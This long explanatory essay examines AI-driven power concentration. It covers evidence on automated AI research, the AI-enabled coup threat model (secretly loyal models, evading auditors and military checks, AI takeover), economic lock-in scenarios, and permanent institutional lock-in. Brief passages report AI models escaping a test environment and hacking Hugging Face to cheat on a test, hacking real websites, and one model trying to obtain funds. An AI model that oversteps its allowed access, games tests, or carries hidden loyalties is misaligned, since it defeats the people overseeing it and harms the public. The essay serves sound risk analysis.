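The companies' own figures do not yet show research running three times as fast. According to *Section 2* of the notes on the system card, Anthropic attributed the jump in Mythos Preview's capabilities to human researchers rather than AI, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The model had beaten the best human results on every automated research task in Anthropic's tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement.

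By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the illustration, a leader working at less than twice the normal speed would finish the year less than 18 months ahead, even if its rival gained nothing.

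That estimate is uncertain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR pointed out that staff surveys like the one Anthropic relied on are often badly calibrated. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no", but in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR allowed for expected corrections and had no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence.

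Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company said AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to guide them or contribute. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is better evidence because it included measurements, whereas an executive has reasons to make a company's progress sound exciting. But the situation may have changed by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke.

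Rival companies' public models have also stayed close in ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general ability in November. About a week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's latest model had roughly tied it.

Outsiders have quickly reproduced some of the most surprising results. In October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a certain kind of logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the central idea ten days before OpenAI's release.

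This evidence is limited because a result is easier to prove again once somebody has shown that it is true, and because a tie between public models does not rule out a large gap between secret ones. The cryptographic discoveries are better evidence because both companies made them independently with unreleased models. The record of 2026 fits better with two or three companies moving ahead of everyone else together than with one company pulling ahead of its competitors. A joint lead would still matter if those companies agreed on what the rest of the world should know.

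### Who decides what to withhold?

Joy faced a similar choice in 2000 between keeping dangerous knowledge in a few hands and making it available to lone attackers. The case for withholding is strong when defenders need time. Project Glasswing's partners could repair thousands of serious flaws before criminals had a tool as good as Mythos Preview for finding them. OpenAI followed the same reasoning in September. It prepared to release its Astra model widely but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

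Withholding a model from the public does not make it harmless, as Anthropic told Axios in November. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. An unreleased model may also be stolen. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies were at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is enough to resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states, so a rival government could steal a capability that a company had hidden from its own country's voters.

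Secrecy also leaves a company to judge its own mistakes. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also did not notice at the time that its models had hacked real websites in three incidents. It found these only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after the trouble at OpenAI. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the company had not fully explained whether these were the only incidents, or how one of its models had tried to obtain funds.

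Anthropic deserves credit for publishing much of this, and Mowshowitz thought it had revealed a good deal that it could have kept quiet. It has also adopted part of what Stix and colleagues recommended. It now reviews a model before wide internal use, and it first ran a limited trial of Model 2 where its controls were better. But the review consisted mostly of internal discussions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report, though it could have.

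A government can independently assess a dangerous method without making it public. US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a few weeks in June 2026, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the cryptographic discovery was genuine, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials could judge the danger of the cryptographic discovery because both companies had reported it, but a company that meant to exploit such a discovery would have had a strong reason not to report it.

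## The coup scenario: how a company's leaders might seize a state

The most extreme thing a company could do with a hidden capability is overthrow its government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small group, or even one person, might illegitimately seize state power in an established democracy by using AI systems in place of human supporters. The researchers think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but make no claim about how many of them would want to try. Davidson said in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, that he would be very surprised if anyone were planning a coup now.

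The argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in early 2025, including systems that beat top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuasion, and robots that can do a soldier's job. Davidson and colleagues estimated how many AI workers one company could run by 2030. They expected the largest company to be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American, so even the low end would equal about five million full-time workers. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast.

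### Why coups need so many people

Anyone who seizes power today needs other people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going, and those people can refuse. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by packing the courts with loyalists. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state over several decades.

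A military coup can succeed with only a small part of the army. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most back the side they expect to win. Before a coup, they may all dislike the government and still obey it because they expect everyone else to. The plotters have to change that expectation, so they capture radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they call the generals to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. If nobody does, a tenth of the army may take power even though the rest preferred the old government.

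A simple model shows why an officer's own preference may count for so little. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer *L*, that betraying the government costs *c* in conscience and broken oaths, and that one officer cannot change the outcome. If the officer gives the coup a probability *p* of success, joining it costs *c* + *L*(1 − *p*) on average, and staying loyal costs *Lp*. Joining is therefore the better choice when

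*p* > 1/2 + *c* / (2*L*).

With *L* = 10 and *c* = 2, the officer joins if the coup seems more than 60 per cent likely to succeed. With *c* = 10, the officer does not join even if the coup is certain to succeed.

American soldiers are probably closer to the second case. Davidson describes them as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues are too. Established democracies almost never have military coups, which is a good reason not to expect one while people still do the fighting. But a machine's makers or owners can set *c* to whatever they choose, so human soldiers' record is weak evidence about an army of robots. Democracies are less secure against executive coups than against military ones, and Davidson cites Hungary as a recent case of a government removing the checks on its own power.

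Civilians can also defeat a coup. AXRP describes a case in Ghana where soldiers who had seized power handed it back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. But a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace striking workers and uncooperative officials. Davidson thinks the danger rises sharply once AI can do this, because a leader whose AI only assists people still needs those people.

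### Three risk factors

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group, with too little regard for the law or the institution it works for. The report describes a hypothetical head of state who insists, during a confrontation with a rival power, that military robots obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. Davidson believes an American robot army loyal to the president would violate the constitution's principles but might not be illegal, because nobody wrote the law with such an army in mind.

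The armed forces might refuse to hand over so much control. Davidson and colleagues expect them to be cautious, but think that fear of falling behind a rival could rush them, especially in wartime. Davidson suggested that a plotter might need to control only 10 per cent of the machines if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The human soldiers would have to do nothing too, so keeping most of them would preserve most of the army's protection against a coup.

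An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been built to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and some later systems might work for the armed forces. As of April 2025, researchers had trained AI systems to deceive users about the systems' intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues worry that outside auditors will not keep up if the company they audit has much better AI than they do.

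Exclusive access means that a few people control far more powerful AI than anyone else. They could ask it for political strategy, use it to take over the army's existing machines, or have it design new weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm. A company could get this far ahead by automating its research in secret. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation.

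The three risk factors offer different opportunities to company leaders and to people who already hold state power:

| Risk factor | Company leader | Head of state or general |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Can demand it from the company's own AI, but not from the army's | The most direct route |
| Secret loyalty | The main route into the army | Possible, but often unnecessary |
| Exclusive access | Available by default | Requires control of an AI project, or privileged access on security grounds |

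A company leader has a harder task than a head of state, who can act openly and call each step legitimate. The company leader would have to keep a secret for years, and a test invented after the plot began might reveal it. The company's main model would probably not control drones directly. Armed forces are likely to use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotters would have to compromise enough of them without alerting military security staff, who already look for foreign tampering. Davidson told AXRP that this might be impossible. The report's analysis therefore also supports the view that governments are the greater danger.

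Few companies have overthrown governments. Davidson mentions the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", but that was a rich company in a poor country, much as the East India Company was strongest where it faced a weak state. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and armies buy from several manufacturers. AI could remove the need for soldiers, and a monopoly on the best AI could make one company the army's only supplier. The report leaves aside a slower path, in which a company becomes so rich that it legally buys most of a country's resources.

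The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview made part of this scenario more feasible. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a model with this ability reduces the number of people a group needs to cause targeted disruption. That is plausible, but disruption is only part of a coup. If Singh is right, a group that had disabled a government's computers would still have to convince the army that the coup had succeeded.

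### How a chief executive might do it

One of the report's fictional plotters is Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government project to build superintelligence in 2030. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. On Cognitive Revolution, Davidson told a similar story about the chief executive of a private company. At each step, a person or a rule could have stopped the plot:

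| What the chief executive does | Who or what could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Has AI take over all the company's research and moves the staff to other work | A board that insists on separate human teams for each stage of development |
| Fears that the government will seize or misuse the technology, and asks an AI adviser what to do | A rule that nobody, including the chief executive, may use a model without safeguards |
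| Approves a plan to make future systems secretly loyal | AI systems that refuse and alert several people, or an employee who reports the order |
| Offers the new systems to the armed forces | Independent auditors with thorough access and comparable AI of their own |
| Lets those systems help to build military robots, drones and communications | Officials who buy from competing suppliers and check the designs |
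| Takes control when someone tries to remove him | Off-switches that do not depend on the AI, and forces that people still command |

In Davidson's story, the chief executive starts out wanting to stop other people from misusing a dangerous technology, and he trusts himself more than the government. The researchers think the most plausible plotters would begin by seeking much more moderate power than rule over a country. Explicit rules would help, because someone who takes small steps for apparently good reasons may never notice when those steps become a coup.

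The first step matters most because it removes the people who could interfere with the rest. In 2023, OpenAI's employees determined who ran the company by threatening to leave, but a company that no longer needs its researchers can ignore such a threat. Employees are also well placed to catch a plot early, because noticing an order to build a hidden loyalty into a model is easier than finding that loyalty in the finished model, as an auditor would have to do.

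### The parallel with AI taking over

Davidson compares this danger with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI has goals its developers did not intend, and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

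Alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend, could prevent a takeover by AI and still leave a coup possible, since a plotter wants AI that does exactly as it is told. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can conceal goals of their own. A plotter could put a large research effort into hiding a loyalty, whereas an AI with unintended goals would have to work out by itself how to pass every test.

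Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, hoped that this resemblance would discourage plotters, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to its maker from everyone else might also be hiding something from its maker. He asked whether the head of an AI company, with a presumably comfortable life, would accept even a one-in-twenty chance of that. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell its AI widely has already accepted much of the risk. But he agreed that a plotter would want to get the AI into the army quickly, before rivals' systems were there too, and that a company worried about its AI's real goals would hesitate.

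Competition between AI companies protects better against a coup than against an AI takeover. If common training methods give one company's AI dangerous goals, other companies' AI may well have them too, and the systems might cooperate. But one executive's plot is no reason to suspect that rival executives are also plotting. Rivals with equally good AI could also detect secret loyalties in a company's AI more easily, and they would want to know why its systems had spread so widely through the army. The close race between the leading AI companies in 2026 is therefore some protection against a coup by any one of them. It restrains a president less, since a president could buy obedient AI systems from any company willing to sell them.

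A coup in one country would become an existential catastrophe only if it led to permanent rule over the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues think this is possible if the coup happens in the country that leads in AI, because very fast progress might give that country an overwhelming advantage. The ruler could then replace even close allies with AI systems and leave those systems to pursue the same goals far into the future. Other states would have strong reasons to resist, and the researchers accept that these states could prevent lock-in if the ruler controlled only one country, although a permanent treaty of non-interference might stop them from trying.

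### Where the 10 per cent comes from

Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10 per cent. That estimate covers coups by presidents as well as by company leaders. Without AI, he would have put the risk of a coup at about 2 per cent, based on existing political trends. He told Cognitive Revolution that he expected AI to keep improving quickly while American politicians showed no interest in regulating AI companies and struggled to restrain the president.

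On AXRP he gave the same figure without a time limit, called it "very made up", and sketched how he had reached it. He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that anyone would take an outrageous step, such as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If these two uncertain steps each had a probability of 40 per cent, their combined probability would be 16 per cent, and the other conditions would need a combined probability of about 60 per cent to bring the total to 10 per cent. If each step had a probability of 20 per cent, the total would fall to 2.5 per cent.

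While explaining this, Davidson wondered whether 10 per cent was too low, because either a company or the government could stage a coup. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. The result depends heavily on guesses that nobody can yet test. The chance that a company's leader would seize the United States and then rule the world permanently must be lower than Davidson's figure, because several more things would have to go right for the plotter.

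### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend requiring AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or create secret loyalties. No one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, so different officers might control different groups of robots. A more speculative proposal would forbid such weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Davidson and colleagues also want independent auditors to examine models, training data and training code, and they want security measures that bind even the most senior executives.

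Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control everything. Buying robots from different manufacturers would not be enough if they all used the same company's AI. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's AI could control a robot while a rival's AI could shut it down.

A rule to follow the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, which is often a dispute about what the law is. Filan also pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and that perfectly law-abiding machines might make a country too stable. A committee could settle doubtful cases, but if all the machines deferred to it completely, the committee could stage a coup. People today would probably ignore a supreme court that gave itself the powers of the other branches of government, and an AI army would need some equivalent of that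 judgement. Davidson agreed that automating an army will settle in advance whom it would support in a crisis, even if nobody has thought about it.

A powerful leader could also remove the safeguards. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that a leader cannot unilaterally abolish government oversight or conditions that a supplier enforces through technical means. Davidson thinks executives usually remove whatever obstructs their immediate work, so a well-designed safeguard that rarely inconveniences them may survive. This reasoning is plausible if a leader drifts towards a coup, but less so if the leader has already decided to attempt one.

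Sharing access to powerful AI would make a coup harder but misuse easier, which is the trade-off that Joy's essay raised. The report's answer differs by capability:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Many employees, and outside auditors |
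| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise a wide range of trusted groups, including all political parties |

The researchers strongly advise against giving any dangerous capability to only one person or group. Withholding it from everyone is safer only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would have exclusive access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing roughly followed the approach in the second row.

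Davidson considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, although he says he has not compared them in depth. He argues that many people want power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, whereas very few people want to kill everyone. This argument supports sharing strategic advice widely, because such advice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whoever has it. The argument is weaker for sharing the ability to design weapons, because one malicious recipient could do enormous harm and each new recipient gives spies another target.

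A government might instead bring all advanced AI development into a single national project, as a US congressional commission has proposed. This could improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but it would leave nobody outside the project with the expertise to audit it and make the army dependent on one supplier. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed project might still be safer than the current situation, in which little restrains either the companies or a president who wants to use their AI. He thought several properly regulated companies would probably be safer than either.

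## Economic lock-in: could a few companies become impossible to displace?

The coup report that Rose Hadshar worked on with Davidson left aside a slower path, in which a company becomes so rich and useful that nobody can risk opposing it. Hadshar (2025) describes this path through a fictional company called Apex AI in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

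### The Apex AI scenario

In 2029, Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its models start to improve very quickly. Competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into one secret project under a council of officials and executives. Apex turns its early lead, which might have lasted only months, into a lasting place in government by obtaining three of the council's nine seats and supplying its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

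By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising as AI takes over jobs. Apex wants to merge with another company, Paradox AI, which would give it 60 per cent of the computing power used for AI in the United States. The president proposes to block the merger but gives up when the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company. The government now depends on AI companies for its income and for forecasts of what restraining them would do.

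In this scenario, the American economy has tripled by 2035 while other countries have stagnated. Apex's and Paradox's systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. The public gets its news and advice through similar systems. The executives could seize power openly but have no need to, because they already get the decisions they want by controlling advice and information. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that elections might continue in such a world, with candidates competing to offer voters material benefits while a few people decided foreign policy and investment.

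The government itself took the most important step towards lock-in when it merged Apex's competitors into a project in which Apex held a third of the seats. Those competitors were only months behind and would otherwise have remained a threat. The British Parliament protected the East India Company's monopoly in a similar way.

Other countries' stagnation is also hard to explain. If the tripling began in 2029, the American economy grew by about 20 per cent a year. If a country with a quarter of world output tripled its economy while the rest of the world didn't grow, it would end up with exactly half. But Chinese developers in the story automated their research within months of Apex, so China's economy should have grown quickly too.

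### Why governments need their citizens

The scenario's second step rests on the theory that states look after people partly because they need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that citizens do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state, like the plotters of a coup, depends on people who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect the public more than voting does. If AI did the work, produced the revenue and guarded the state, people could still vote but would lose that protection.

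They make a similar argument about the economy. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, most of which they earn by working. The government could replace lost wages with payments from taxes on AI, but people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on them.

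Most people could lose power even without a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people closely involved in decisions to lose business to companies that let AI decide, so competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI. Splitting Apex into ten companies might make each one easier to displace but still leave most people powerless.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because a gradual decline gives people time to react. Several years of rising unemployment would probably anger voters well before they lost all their influence.

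Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse" in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, gains little by educating its people or helping them to prosper. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to have the same incentives. They suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from such sources:

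| State | Source of revenue | Share of state revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Average OECD country, 2022 | Corporate taxes | 11.5% |
| Norway | Oil | About 30% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining | About a third |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |

These figures also show that the share explains little by itself. Norway and the Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, but Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, while almost three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the stable democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. They cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the research is encouraging for democracies that will have working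 institutions when advanced AI arrives.

Some autocrats also share resource wealth with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear. They add that rulers have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, but AI does not run out.

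The comparison with oil gives more reason to fear governments than companies. It explains why a state might neglect its citizens, but not why it would obey the companies that fund it. In Saudi Arabia the rulers, not the oil company's managers, decide how to spend the money. A government that relied on a few AI companies for revenue would be tempted to take them over, and it could do so as long as it controlled the police and the data centres were on its territory. The companies would be safe only if officials could not run the systems without them, or had come to trust their advice as completely as Apex's council did.

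### From 1 per cent of the world economy to half

Hadshar also considers whether a company or country could "outgrow the world" and become richer than everyone else combined. Walmart's revenue equals about 0.6 per cent of world output, and revenue overstates a company's share for the reasons Larks gave. But an AI company could sell labour, which is much more valuable than groceries. Employers around the world spend about $50 trillion a year on human labour, roughly half of world output, and might eventually spend a similar share on AI labour.

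Suppose that a company earns 1 per cent of world output and grows 20 per cent a year faster than the world economy, so that its share is multiplied by 1.2 every year. After *t* years its share is

1% × 1.2^*t*

which reaches half when 1.2^*t* = 50. That takes ln 50 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 21 years. The result depends heavily on the growth advantage:

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% |
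|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 80 |
| 10% | 24 | 41 |
| 20% | 13 | 21 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 |

The formula stops making sense soon afterwards, since it gives the company 114 per cent of world output after 26 years. A very large company makes up much of the economy it is supposed to be outgrowing, so it is more realistic to compare its output with everyone else's. If the company starts with 1/99 of everyone else's output and that ratio grows by 20 per cent a year, it needs about 25 years to reach half of world output and another 25 to reach 99 per cent.

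Companies don't normally keep such an advantage for decades. High profits attract competitors, who copy the product or hire away the staff. A company eventually runs out of new customers, its suppliers demand more, and governments tax it, regulate it or break it up. AI could weaken some of these limits, because a company could enter one industry after another with copies of the same system. But the price of AI labour would fall as it became plentiful, so a company's share of the world's income might shrink even as it did more of the world's work. The company would also need paying customers, and people who had lost their wages could not afford its products.

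Early growth can be misleading when projected forward. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. The last figure is about 0.04 per cent of world output. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold each year, as it did in 2025, it would reach half of world output in a little over three years, which is absurd. With the 20 per cent advantage in the example, reaching that share would take about 39 years.

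Hadshar lists what an actor would need to outgrow the world deliberately. It would have to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise it would cut itself off from an economy larger than its own. It would also have to give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that a faction within it might later use the same strategy. A superpower comes much closer to meeting these conditions than any existing company does. The strategy is a way for an already dominant actor to complete its domination, so it would be of little use to a company with 1 per cent of world output.

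### Who has the chips and the models?

AI computing power is already much more concentrated than income. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This agrees with the figure Volker Türk cited.

The companies that own the chips often don't build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. In a more tentative analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably still used less than half.

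This division of roles gives the owners some power over the developers, but competition among owners limits that power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. A leading developer can sometimes rent computing capacity even from a competitor, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier but could also help it extend its lead.

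The leaders' share could grow quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their supply each year while the world triples its own. Their share grows by a third a year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the world's total supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and would have to more than double every year to sustain the earlier pace of growth. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Two companies could therefore control most AI computing power long before any company controlled much of the world economy.

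Few companies build the best models. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count "three—maybe three and a half" frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The AI newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, meaning models whose parameters are private.

Many more organisations publish open-weight models, which are somewhat less capable. Epoch AI once estimated that these models lag by three months on average, and Goldstein and Salib estimated about six. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers cannot train their models on the questions. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

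These estimates compare open models with publicly available closed models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its true lead is three months longer than the estimate. Even a lead of about a year would not make a company impossible to displace unless it did something irreversible in that time.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then

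*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market at a lower cost than several could. Railways are the classic example, since a second track between the same two towns costs a great deal and adds little. Training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company gains customers. Those customers also supply data that can improve the model and attract more customers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, develops the legal case for intervention. Its suggestions include regulating AI companies like utilities, financing competitors and creating a public alternative.

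Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They describe a model that costs $1 billion to train and about $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion. One company could serve all the customers for $6 billion. Two companies with half the customers each would both spend $1 billion on training and $2.5 billion on running their models, for a total of $7 billion. This is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, despite the essay's title, but the second company adds only a sixth to the total cost, and the revenue easily covers both companies' costs.

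If training cost $5 billion instead, one company would spend $10 billion and two would spend $15 billion between them. A market with $13 billion in revenue could then support only one. So the dispute depends on whether the cost of building a leading model grows faster than the market for it. The $1 billion training figure leaves out research and failed experiments, which every frontier company has to pay for. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that these companies lose money overall, mainly because they invest heavily in research and growth.

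Their best argument is that a competitor need not match the leader. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so after *t* months a model that first cost *F* costs

*F* × 2^(−*t*/8)

A model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $500 million eight months later and $125 million after two years. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a slightly weaker model can be far cheaper. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek's research, but Goldstein and Salib answer that later companies can reuse it.

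Such followers stop a leader from charging high prices for long. During 2025, the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (pieces of text), even though the new model was better. Goldstein and Salib also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017. Google had money and data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

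Their answer on data looks weaker. They argue that companies now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies therefore need good problems more than many users. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. If so, a company with more customers would again have an advantage followers could not easily copy.

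Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should do nothing about market power in AI for now. They think temporary profits encourage innovation and that utility-style regulation would slow it. Their argument covers the models companies sell, and they agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. It barely covers the case of a company that keeps its best model for its own research, which gives followers less to learn from.

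AI companies could be powerful even if they face competition. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, together about 6 per cent of world output, but competition keeps their profits to 1 per cent of revenue. Goldstein and Salib still call such companies "immensely powerful". Customers could switch between them, but a government whose economy depended on all four would find it hard to restrain them as a group.

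### Could software make the arrangement permanent?

A dominant company's rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to do any human task could keep an institution in power for millions of years. Past regimes have fallen to foreign invasion, the ageing and death of their leaders, new technologies that changed people's values, and revolt. An institution with no serious rivals would be safe from invasion, its software would not age, and automated forces built to obey it would not change sides.

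A company trying to make its position permanent would first have to preserve its goals. Written instructions, such as constitutions, become ambiguous when circumstances change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goals in an AI system that has learned in detail what the founders would have wanted, so that it can judge new cases.

Computers can copy such a system almost perfectly by keeping several versions and following the majority. Suppose that each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of storing a particular piece of information wrongly. The chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is

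3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 1 in 100,000. A fire could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would have to keep them in different places.

Making AI faithfully pursue the stored goals is harder, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. A system that starts out obedient might also change as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could use a fresh copy of the original system to check important decisions, or have many systems with different experiences vote on them. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to the possibility of complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are more confident that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself.

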